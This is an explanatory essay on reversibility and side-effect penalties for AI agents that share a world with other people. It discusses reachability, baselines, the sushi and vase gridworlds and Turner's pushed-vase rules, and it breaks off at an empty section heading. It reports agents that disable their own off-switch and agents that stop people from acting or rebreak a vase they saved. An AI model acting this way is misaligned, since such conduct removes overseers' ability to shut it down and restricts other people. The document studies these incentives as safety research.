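# Reversibility when other agents act, remember and respond

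## Reversibility for one agent, and what changes when there are others

An action is reversible if the agent that took it can return the world to an earlier state. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a robot, a program or a person. Reversibility matters in AI safety because an agent that can undo its mistakes can make some without lasting harm. Also, "do nothing you can't take back" seems like a rule we could give a machine without first listing everything people care about. Researchers in automated planning also study which sequences of actions undo others.

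Most standard definitions of reversibility describe a single agent in a world that otherwise runs by fixed rules. In homes and offices and on file servers, other people and machines also change things, remember what they saw and adjust to what the agent does, and nobody can return those people and machines to their earlier state. This makes it unclear what would count as undoing an action, or whose ability to undo things should be protected. Another concern is that an agent told to keep things reversible may do so by stopping everyone else from changing them.

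### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in it. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the vase is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping left or lifting the vase. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what the robot does in each situation, and it may involve chance. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, a reward for doing the task and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before.

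*Reachability* measures how surely and how quickly the robot can get from one state to another if it tries. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where x is the present state, y is the state to reach, and N is the number of steps the trip takes. E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that makes slow trips count for less, and a trip that never arrives counts as 0.

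Suppose the robot has put the vase on the floor and needs three steps to return it: lift, carry, and set down on the shelf. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the earlier state is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the vase is broken and the robot can't mend it, the reachability is 0. One can also work backwards from the goal, which scores 1. Each earlier state scores γ times the average score of the states that the best action leads to, so the scores are 1, 0.9, 0.81, and 0.729. If the robot had a one-in-five chance of dropping and breaking the vase while lifting it, the reachability would be 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.58. With γ = 1, speed doesn't matter and reachability is the probability of ever getting back, here 0.8.

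The score depends on how much detail the state includes. In one of the small grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues use, a robot can push a box to the right and then push it back, but the robot ends up on the other side of the box. The exact earlier state can't be reached, so the reachability is 0, though most people would say the box is back where it was.

Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the change, so "the vase cannot come back" means only that this robot cannot bring it back. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a function that rises as time passes, so that states with more broken vases score higher. They noticed that data from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery, could reverse the scores, because the broken vases would come first and the whole ones later. They settled on data from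 an agent acting at random, which isn't skilled enough to repair anything.

Two early uses of the idea were in robot learning. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricted a learning agent to exploration policies that let it return to its home state with a probability chosen by the user. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), simulated robots learned a second policy for undoing the task, which took over whenever the next move was rated too hard to undo.

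### What the one-agent model leaves out

The model assumes that the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about methods that preserve the agent's ability to return to the starting state, which they say work where nothing else changes the environment. If a person in the room eats lunch, the robot can no longer return to the starting state, even though it did nothing to cause the change. A robot penalized for that loss has a reason to stop the person from eating.

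In the single-agent account, the state includes the room but not people's memories, so putting the vase back on the shelf counts as a complete return even if its owner watched the whole thing. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts the actions of tool-using AI agents by how far they can be undone, uses a stricter standard. Exact restoration requires that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state, and deleting a public message does not meet that condition. A modeller can include memories in the state, but exact returns then become rare.

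Nobody reacts in a Markov decision process, either. The probabilities are fixed, so the same action in the same state has the same odds on the first day and the hundredth. But an owner who has found the vase on the floor twice may start locking the cabinet, and then the three-step return that scored 0.729 last week is no longer available.

Someone can also reset the world. Trial-and-error training normally proceeds in episodes, with a fresh start after each. On real robots, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, this often means that a human puts everything back by hand. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured what happens to simulated robots when nobody does. Their benchmark can enlarge the irreversible part of a task while leaving a safe route to the goal open. As that part grew, learners without resets, including the method from *Leave no Trace*, got permanently stuck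 more and more often. In a task where a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table, the share of test runs that ended stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95, while the same kind of learner with resets stayed at zero. Adding a shelf within the arm's reach to catch falling objects also reduced the share to zero for learners without resets, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures rather than the difficulty of the task. Getting stuck is not inevitable, since in a simpler navigation task one method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings eventually found a way past the trap.

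If an agent has a 1% chance of falling into a trap at each step, the probability that it is still free after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. After 1,000 steps, it is about 4 in 100,000. Resets stop this risk from accumulating, but they do not make any single step safer.

A simulator can undo more than tidying can. To test whether a state is recoverable, Shaik and Venkataraman's software saves the entire simulation, tries to get back to the start, and then restores the save. If the simulation included a bystander, restoring the save would also reset the bystander's memory. Real people's memories can't be reset this way, so the technician who puts the cup back on the table remembers having done so and may be growing tired of doing it.

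Learning without resets is harder in theory as well as in practice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Without that assumption, a new learner may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which. Their solution brings another agent back into the model, a mentor who always shows the learner what to do when asked. If the learner can apply lessons from one situation to similar ones, its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero.

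### Several agents at once

A *stochastic game* is the usual way to model several agents. At every step each agent picks an action, and the next state depends on the current state and all of these actions. With two agents, the probability of the next state z is p(z | x, a₁, a₂), instead of p(z | x, a) in the one-agent model. Each agent has its own policy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman note in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007) that the game is a Markov decision process if only one agent ever has more than one action.

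This accounts for changes the robot didn't cause, and it allows for reactions, since the other agents' policies can respond to what the robot did. It doesn't provide a reset. It also breaks the reachability formula, because the number of steps N now depends on what every agent does, and "max over policies" covers only the robot's policy. Using the formula therefore requires an assumption about the other agents' policies.

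Suppose a robot has slid a heavy bookcase down a step from the hall into the garage, and lifting it back up takes two lifters. A neighbour, Maya, will pass through the garage once this evening, and then the door will lock permanently. If she and the robot both lift, the bookcase returns to the hall; otherwise it stays in the garage. With γ = 1, reachability is a probability, so let P(π, σ) be the probability that the bookcase returns to the hall when the robot follows policy π and Maya follows policy σ. The question of whether the robot can undo what it did then has three readings.

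| Reading | Assumption about Maya | Reachability of the earlier state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others keep to a fixed policy | She lifts half the time, whatever the robot does | max over π of P(π, σ) | 0.5 |
| The others help | She does whatever best serves the return | max over π and σ of P(π, σ) | 1 |
| The others oppose | She does whatever most hinders the return | max over π of the minimum over σ of P(π, σ) | 0 |

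The room, the bookcase and the robot's abilities are the same in every row. The values always run from oppose, the lowest, to help, the highest, because whatever the robot does, Maya's actual policy can be no worse for it than her worst policy and no better than her best.

It matters that there is only one chance. If Maya came by every evening and lifted half the time, the probability of getting the bookcase back would be 0.75 after two evenings and about 0.97 after five, and with no deadline it would reach 1. The fixed and the helping neighbour would then give the same probability, and they would differ only if speed counts. With γ = 0.9 per evening, the fixed reading gives R = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5R), or about 0.82, against 0.9 if she helps at once. If she opposes, R is still 0.

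Computer science already distinguishes the help and oppose readings. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) wanted to state precisely that a processor never gets permanently locked out of a memory cell. In an older logic, they could state only that all the processors together can give it access, which they call "collaborative possibility". In their own logic, they could state that the processor gets access no matter what the others do, which they call "adversarial possibility". A system can have the first without the second, as the bookcase does.

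De Alfaro and colleagues study the adversarial case with chance added. One player tries to reach a target state, the other tries to prevent it, and both move at the same time. The value of the game is the highest probability of reaching the target that the first player can guarantee, or get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, against every policy of the second. When the target is the earlier state, this is the oppose reading.

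Their examples show that a player can have a chance of reaching a goal above 0 even when an opponent tries to prevent it. In one, a player throws a snowball at one of two windows while an opponent chooses which window to stand behind. Any predictable thrower can miss forever, but one who tosses a coin hits with probability 1/2 in a single round and, if the rounds go on, with probability 1. Maya does better than the snowball's target because refusing to lift works whatever the robot does, so she doesn't have to guess. In another example, a player hides behind a hill from an opponent with a single snowball and wants to get home dry. Running with probability 0.01 in each round gets the player home dry at least 99% of the time. Smaller probabilities do better still, but no policy makes it certain. If the opponent just waits, the 99% policy takes a hundred rounds on average. Undiscounted reachability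 ignores this delay, while a γ below 1 would penalize it.

With more than two agents, there are readings between help and oppose. The 1998 version of *Concurrent Reachability Games* considers what a chosen team can ensure whatever everyone outside it does. This becomes the help reading if the team includes every agent, and the oppose reading if it includes only the robot. A team of the robot and Maya against an unfriendly landlord would fall in between. For games where players take turns, *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) describes a notation for asking directly for the highest probability that a team can guarantee.

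Planning research has a similar but distinct pair of terms. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on a distinction between weak reversibility, where a return to an earlier state may succeed, and strong reversibility, where some policy guarantees it. The uncertainty arises because the agent's own actions can have several outcomes. In the paper's example, a shopping agent places an order and then wants to get back to the state where the item was in the cart. If the order has shipped, the cheapest way back costs 12: 10 to return the item, 1 to search again and 1 to put the item in the cart. The last step can fail because the item may become unavailable. The agent then has to search and try again, so it is certain to get back eventually, but the total cost has no upper limit.

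The certainty depends on a fairness assumption that an action the agent repeats forever will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes. This is reasonable for a shop's stock but not for an opponent, since Maya can refuse every evening for the rest of her life. Weak reversibility resembles the help reading, with luck in place of the neighbour, but strong reversibility guarantees less than the oppose reading does.

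The help reading can be the sensible one when help is part of the design. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mentions a system, Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a robotic teacher supplies the resets while a humanoid robot learns. In one *REVERSAL-BENCH* task, by contrast, two robot arms share a table with a gap between their areas that neither can reach. An object that falls into the gap can't be recovered even with both arms helping, so its reachability is 0 on all three readings. This is the closest equivalent in a shared world to the broken vase. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that the agent already be able to put the old state back without another person's intervention, so the bookcase fails their test even if Maya is willing to help.

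None of the readings is safe to give a machine as a goal without further thought. Suppose a designer penalizes the robot for any loss of reachability. On the oppose reading, "vase on the shelf" scores 0 as long as Maya can carry off the vase before the robot gets to it, so the robot can raise the score by locking her out. The help reading removes that reason to restrict her but creates another, because the bookcase can be put back only while Maya is around to lift it, and her moving to another town therefore counts as damage. With a fixed policy, the robot has both reasons, in proportion to how likely she is to interfere or help, and if it can change her habits, it has a reason to do that too.

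## The sushi belt: how a penalty for irreversible change makes an agent stop others

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant to test whether a penalty for irreversible change makes an agent restrict other people. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has an unrelated task: it earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do by either of two equally long routes. One route avoids the dish, while the other goes through the dish's square and pushes it off the belt, so the person gets nothing to eat.

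The restaurant is a *gridworld*, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, and the belt advances one square after each move. Pushing the dish away to stop the person from eating it would be *interference*, which means departing from the default course of action for a reason other than the task. Because the routes are equally long, neither is better for the task, and even a small penalty can determine which one the agent takes.

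The person in this world eats whatever arrives and doesn't react if nothing does. This matches one of the three assumptions about Maya and the bookcase, that the other person keeps to a fixed policy.

### Three baselines and three measures of change

Each penalty in the experiment measures how far the world is from a *baseline*. After each action the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight that the designer sets. The weight leaves room for changes that the task requires. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Breaking a vase to save a few steps doesn't pay, because arriving slightly sooner is worth little.

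Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had acted as it did before that.

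If the agent leaves the dish alone and the person eats it, the starting-state baseline still has sushi on the belt, while both inaction baselines have an empty plate.

The stepwise baseline comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which ties each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people's purposes. Choosing the starting state means assuming that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. Choosing inaction means assuming that processes already under way will put things in order. Choosing stepwise inaction means assuming that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, which Turner and colleagues meant to allow for the responses of people nearby.

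The deviation measure d is a separate choice. The simplest is *unreachability*, which uses the reachability R defined earlier:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The penalty is 0 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if the agent can never reach it. Its weakness is that it cannot exceed 1, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability* fixes this by counting every state that the agent can no longer reach as easily as it could from the baseline:

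d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Take a room with two vases, which has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the baseline has both vases whole. From there, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only two of them, and the penalty is 2/4. After breaking both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

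*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ over n goals of |V(s′) − V(s)|

V is the most reward the agent could collect from a state if it pursued that goal. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues call their method *attainable utility preservation*. Their formula uses the stepwise baseline and adds up |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| over the goals, where Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent can get for a goal after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals don't have to be meaningful. Their experiments used 30 randomly chosen reward functions, on the theory that an action that makes the agent less able to achieve many arbitrary goals probably also makes it less able to achieve the goals people care about.

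### What the agents did with the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates during training. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds. The researchers judged the agent by a score it never observed, which was 1 if it reached the goal and left the dish alone, and 0 if it took the dish off the belt.

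An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no preference between the routes and usually happened to take the harmless one. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both reduced the score to 0. With either inaction baseline, all three measures gave nearly perfect scores.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. The agent still took the sushi, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the zeros. The same procedure somewhat overstates the successes, since a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to tune against.

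A simplified restaurant with four states shows why the starting-state penalties fail. The dish is at the start of the belt, on the left counter, on the right counter, or eaten. The agent can take the dish off the belt, move it between the counters and put it in front of the person, but can't return it to the start of the belt. With γ = 1, the penalties are as follows.

| What happens | States still reachable | Unreachability from starting state | Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | Relative reachability, inaction baseline |
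|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person eats the dish | Eaten | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| The agent moves the dish to a counter | Left counter, right counter, eaten | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability gives a penalty three times as large when someone eats the dish as when the agent takes it. The agent avoids most of the penalty by keeping the dish, because a dish on the counter can still be moved to several places that are out of reach once it has been eaten.

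Plain unreachability avoids this fault because the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The same happened in the full gridworld, where the agent had no way to restore the starting state. This is luck, because if the agent could put the dish back at the start of the belt, unreachability would be 0 for taking the sushi and 1 for letting the person eat it, and the agent would interfere. The constant penalty also causes failures elsewhere. In the gridworld with a box in the way, where any push is irreversible, agents with this measure pushed the box into a corner permanently, whichever baseline they used.

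The last column of the table has a 0 in both rows, so with the inaction baseline, taking the dish neither lowers nor raises the agent's penalty. If the only short route to the goal went through the dish, this penalty wouldn't deter the agent. A version that counted gains in reachability as well as losses would give a penalty of 1/2 for taking the dish, because two states remain reachable that would otherwise be lost. Changing the baseline therefore removes a motive for interfering, but whether it also protects the diner depends on the deviation measure.

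Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in another gridworld, in which a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. Here too, the person is part of the environment rather than an agent. Their method left the pallet alone, as did relative reachability with an inaction baseline. When they replaced their method's stepwise baseline with the starting state and changed nothing else, the agent went out of its way to stop the pallet.

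### Saving a vase and then breaking it

The inaction baseline has its own fault, called *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work to bring the world closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken by the end, so a whole vase counts as a deviation and brings a penalty at every step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt.

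Agents without a penalty scored 0.98 in this world. With the inaction baseline and a discount for slow trips, unreachability and relative reachability scored 0. Without the discount, the versions that count only losses did well, because an agent that has taken the vase off can always put it back, so removing it incurs no penalty. Every version that also counts gains led to offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, no version led to offsetting, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and from the next step on the baseline includes the intact vase.

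Offsetting matters more when other people are around, because they build on what they find. Naiff and Goel point out in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. A robot that moves a desk in March and moves it back in October may be taking it from someone who has run cables to it. Moving it back brings the room closer to the baseline but leaves that person worse off.

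Some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops should close it again. Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task or only a means to it. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting, which is one reason it handles some delayed effects badly. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), a forum post under the name Vika, Krakovna proposed keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward instead. If the agent is rewarded for every moment the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it, it loses reward by breaking the vase afterwards. Where that isn't practical, she suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward.

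In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections to rewarding finished states. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The last objection is serious here because the reward would replace a motive for breaking vases with a motive for controlling people. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

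### A definition of interference

The sushi experiment relies on an informal idea of interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, made it exact. The designer first names a *baseline policy*, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. Then one removes the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. The value of a policy π is then

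W(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the extra rewards at successive steps. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. In other words, an agent with no job to do could still gain by departing from the default.

This definition doesn't count it as interference when an agent stops people from turning it off so that it can finish its task, because the agent does so for the sake of the task. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behavior with the inaction baseline, in a gridworld where the episode ends early unless the agent disables a switch. Agents whose relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents whose penalty also counted gains left it alone. By default the agent would soon be off and unable to do anything, so disabling the switch is a large gain in ability,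 which a penalty that counts only losses ignores. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

The extra reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 starts from a reason for minding side effects in the first place: someone may want the agent to do something else later in the same world. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. In the simplest version, each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and the extra reward in state s is

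β · D(s) · Σ over tasks i of F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, which the paper assumes is the same for every task. V_i(s) is the reachability of task i's goal from s, measured as the average of γ^N. D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, as if the current task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If the only possible future task is to return to the start, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility.

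On its own, this reward creates an interference incentive. Suppose the world has two states, dish uneaten and dish eaten, and the default leads from the first to the second in one step. The agent can hold the dish back, but nobody can bring back an eaten dish. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and the two future tasks are equally likely. If the agent holds the dish back, it has already completed the task "uneaten", which scores 1, and is one step away from completing "eaten", which scores 0.9, so the average is 0.95. If it follows the default, "uneaten" scores 0 and "eaten" scores 1, so the average is only 0.5, and the agent therefore does better by keeping the person from eating.

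To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues filter out tasks that wouldn't have been possible by default. They imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same number of steps. Both agents attempt the future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The value of the task becomes the average of γ^max(N, N′), where N is the real agent's number of steps and N′ is the second agent's. The real agent gets no credit for a task that the second agent can't complete, and no extra credit for being faster. In the sushi example, the second agent is in the state where the person has eaten, so the "uneaten" task has no value.

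| Choice | Value of "uneaten" | Value of "eaten" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the dish back, no filter | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Follow the default, no filter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hold the dish back, with filter | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Follow the default, with filter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

These are averages after one step. The definition requires adding up the discounted rewards from the beginning. Without the filter, and with β set to 1, W is 0.95 for holding the dish back and 0.545 for the default. With the filter, the values are 0.5 and 0.545.

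The incentive doesn't depend on the tasks being equally likely. Without the filter, holding the dish back is better whenever F(uneaten) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(eaten). With γ = 0.9, this holds when the uneaten dish has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being the next task. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller that chance can be, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by making such tasks unlikely.

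### Worlds with chance in them

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the filter removes every interference incentive in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible outcome. Because the waiting rule uses max(N, N′), which is never smaller than N′, no policy can score higher on any future task than the second agent would by itself, and an agent that follows the default scores exactly that much. In such worlds, the filtered reward also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

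The proof doesn't apply to worlds with chance events, which include any world with real people. In the paper's example, the agent's default is to stand still in a room, and there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase. For tasks that need a whole vase, and ignoring delays, the agent gets credit only if the vase survives both in its own world and in a separate simulation of the default. If the agent stands still, each vase survives with probability 0.9, so both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it blocks the door, its own vase is certain to survive, and the probability that both survive rises to 0.9. So the filtered reward again gives the agent an incentive to keep the person out.

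Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the default world should include the person's visit if the person was going to come in, and leave it out otherwise. Standing still then scores 0.9, because the two vases either both break or both survive, and blocking the door also scores 0.9. In a simulator, this can be done by running both worlds with the same random seed. Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out whether the person would have come in, and the paper leaves open how to do this in practice.

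Its own sushi test is deterministic. Unlike in the earlier layout, the route past the sushi is longer than the direct route, so the agent has to go out of its way to interfere. The agent interfered in every episode with the unfiltered reward and in none with the filtered one. Agents with no extra reward never interfered either. Nor did agents rewarded for reversibility, because the starting state was again out of reach whatever they did. These agents calculated the values of future tasks exactly. When a neural network estimated the values instead, as it would have to in larger worlds, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the filter and 0.05 with it, over 50 seeds.

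In four other gridworlds, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, the neural-network agents caused the same average number of side effects with and without the filter. The agents with a reward for reversibility failed in three of the four because those tasks required an irreversible action, after which further side effects couldn't reduce that reward.

### Who decides what "doing nothing" is?

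In a gridworld, "do nothing" is one of the actions an agent can take. In the sushi experiment, it means an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Another definition compares the world with one in which nobody ever deployed the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. A robot standing still in a doorway is doing nothing by the first definition, but people still have to walk around it. The designer has to choose between the definitions, and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) assume that the baseline policy is already given.

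The default can also be disastrous. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent with the stepwise baseline would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that a baseline of doing nothing from the start can have the same problem, because if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, doing nothing still ends in a crash.

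A better default for the car would be to keep following the road, but someone who knows what driving involves has to supply it. This gives up part of the original appeal of having a rule that works without a list of what people care about. A commenter on Vika's post suggested training a deliberately simple policy to represent what normally happens. Another possible default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Kosoy, in which the reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. The proposal is meant for judging an agent's performance, not for measuring side effects. Using it as a baseline for side effects would require predicting what the person would do, and a poor prediction could cause the agent to interfere with others again.

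Even when everyone agrees on the default, it may not be what anyone wants to happen. Another commenter asked whether a measure should treat a good default differently from a bad one. Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone would have died had the agent not been deployed, that death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a reasonable way to decide what the agent caused, but an incomplete guide to what it should do. With the filter, the agent lets the person eat the sushi, which is right because we are happy for them to eat. But it would also let them eat if they were allergic to the fish, and in the room with the vase it would let the clumsy visitor in. Any reason to step in has to come from the task reward or some other rule.

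A further difficulty arises when small actions have large consequences. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger could affect the weather, which could delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Almost every action then looks like a huge change compared with doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for such changes will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, stop avoiding the side effects that matter. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because the weather can change coarse features too.

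### Tests in larger worlds

The gridworlds have few states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for making or removing certain cells, and in doing so it can destroy patterns of green cells unrelated to its task. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the game had run without the agent, so the evaluation itself uses an inaction baseline.

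The method reduced side effects in all four tasks using a single goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. In the easiest building task, its side-effect score was 27.8% of an ordinary agent's. In a version with more green cells, the score was 63%, and the agent also earned less reward. In a task of removing cells, the method prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. The most relevant task here has *spawners*, which create new yellow cells at random, so the agent isn't the only source of change. In that task, the side-effect score was 39% of the ordinary agent's and the reward was 111%. When the weight of the penalty was raised far enough, the agent stopped moving.

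The researchers also tested a penalty for any difference from the starting state. In two of the three tasks without spawners, it prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, though the agent earned less reward. With spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This fits the sushi result, since comparing the world with its starting state can work well until something other than the agent changes it.

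But a spawner is a poor stand-in for a person, because it has no goals or memory and responds to the agent only through the rules of the game. Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent. The side-effect score also counts only green cells, so an agent could clear a spawner's yellow cells without directly affecting the score. The experiment provides good evidence that the method scales to complicated surroundings, but almost none about whether it leaves other people free to act.

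More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjusted the penalty's weight during use. But they assume that the designer's chosen default is harmless, and their tests on software problems and text-based games include no other agent that learns from what the first one does.

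## The pushed vase: who answers for what others do in response

The diner in the sushi restaurant eats whatever arrives and never reacts to the agent. In 2018 Alexander Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, published a thought experiment about a person who does react. A machine pushes a vase to the left, which makes it possible for a person to break it, and the person does. The vase would still be whole if either the machine or the person had left it alone. A designer who penalizes the machine for side effects has to decide whether the broken vase is one of them. Turner argued that either decision gives the machine a bad incentive.

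### Three rules for listing what the machine caused

Turner modelled the situation as a stochastic game in which either player can do nothing on any turn. Let effects(H, M) be the set of immediate and delayed side effects that result when the person follows policy H and the machine follows policy M. Let M:t be the policy of following M for the first t turns and then doing nothing, so M:0 never acts. Subtracting one set from another leaves the effects that are only in the first.

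The simplest game lasts one turn. Turner's example is a control panel with two buttons. One razes a city and earns the machine 0.001 units of utility, and the other does nothing. The machine gets a penalty for

effects(H, M) − effects(H, M:0)

which is everything that happens and wouldn't have happened if the machine had done nothing. This is the inaction baseline again, applied to events instead of reachable states.

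Over several turns, the person can watch the machine and change plans. Suppose every button is available on every turn, and the person, having seen the machine press one, presses another that floods a cellar. If the machine had done nothing, the person would have done something else and the cellar would be dry, so the one-turn rule puts the flood on the machine's list. Turner thought this ignored the person's right to change their mind, and replaced the rule with

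effects(H, M) − effects(H|M, M:0)

where H|M is what the person would do after watching the machine carry out M. In the comparison world the machine does nothing, but the person behaves as though it had acted and floods the cellar there too. The flood therefore drops off the list. This might be called the fixed-options rule, because it works only if the machine's actions never change what the person is able to do.

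Pushing the vase does change that. In the comparison world, the vase hasn't moved, so the person can't break it when they swing. The vase breaks only in the actual world, so the machine gets a penalty for the person's decision.

For the general case, Turner compared the two worlds turn by turn. For each turn t, one simulation has the machine follow its plan through that turn and then stop, while the other has it stop one turn earlier. Any effect that appears only in the first simulation goes on the list. Turner's first version ended there, and it had a flaw. If the machine pushes a vase off a table and catches it, the simulation that stops after the push contains a broken vase, although no vase broke. The final rule keeps only the effects that also occur, at the same time step, in the actual outcome. One way to write it is

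effects(H, M) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(H:t, M:t) − effects(H:t, M:t−1)]

where ∩ keeps what two sets have in common, ⋃ₜ collects the results for all turns, and H:t means that the person also stops acting after turn t.

In the vase example, the first comparison puts only the push on the list, because both players then stop and the vase stays whole. In the second, the person breaks the vase in both simulations, whatever the machine does on that turn, so the break cancels out. Stopping the person in the first comparison is essential, because if they kept reacting, the vase would break only in the simulation with the push, and the machine would be penalized.

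| Rule | What the machine does in the comparison | Penalty for the flooded cellar? | Penalty for the broken vase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn | Nothing, and the person responds to that | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-options | Nothing, but the person acts as if it had acted | No | Yes |
| Turn-by-turn | Stops one turn earlier | No | No |

The number of simulations grows with the number of turns but not with the number of people. However, Turner made the demanding assumptions that the machine predicts everyone perfectly and can identify every agent in its surroundings, and acknowledged that identifying agents reliably would be hard.

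### Clinginess and scapegoating

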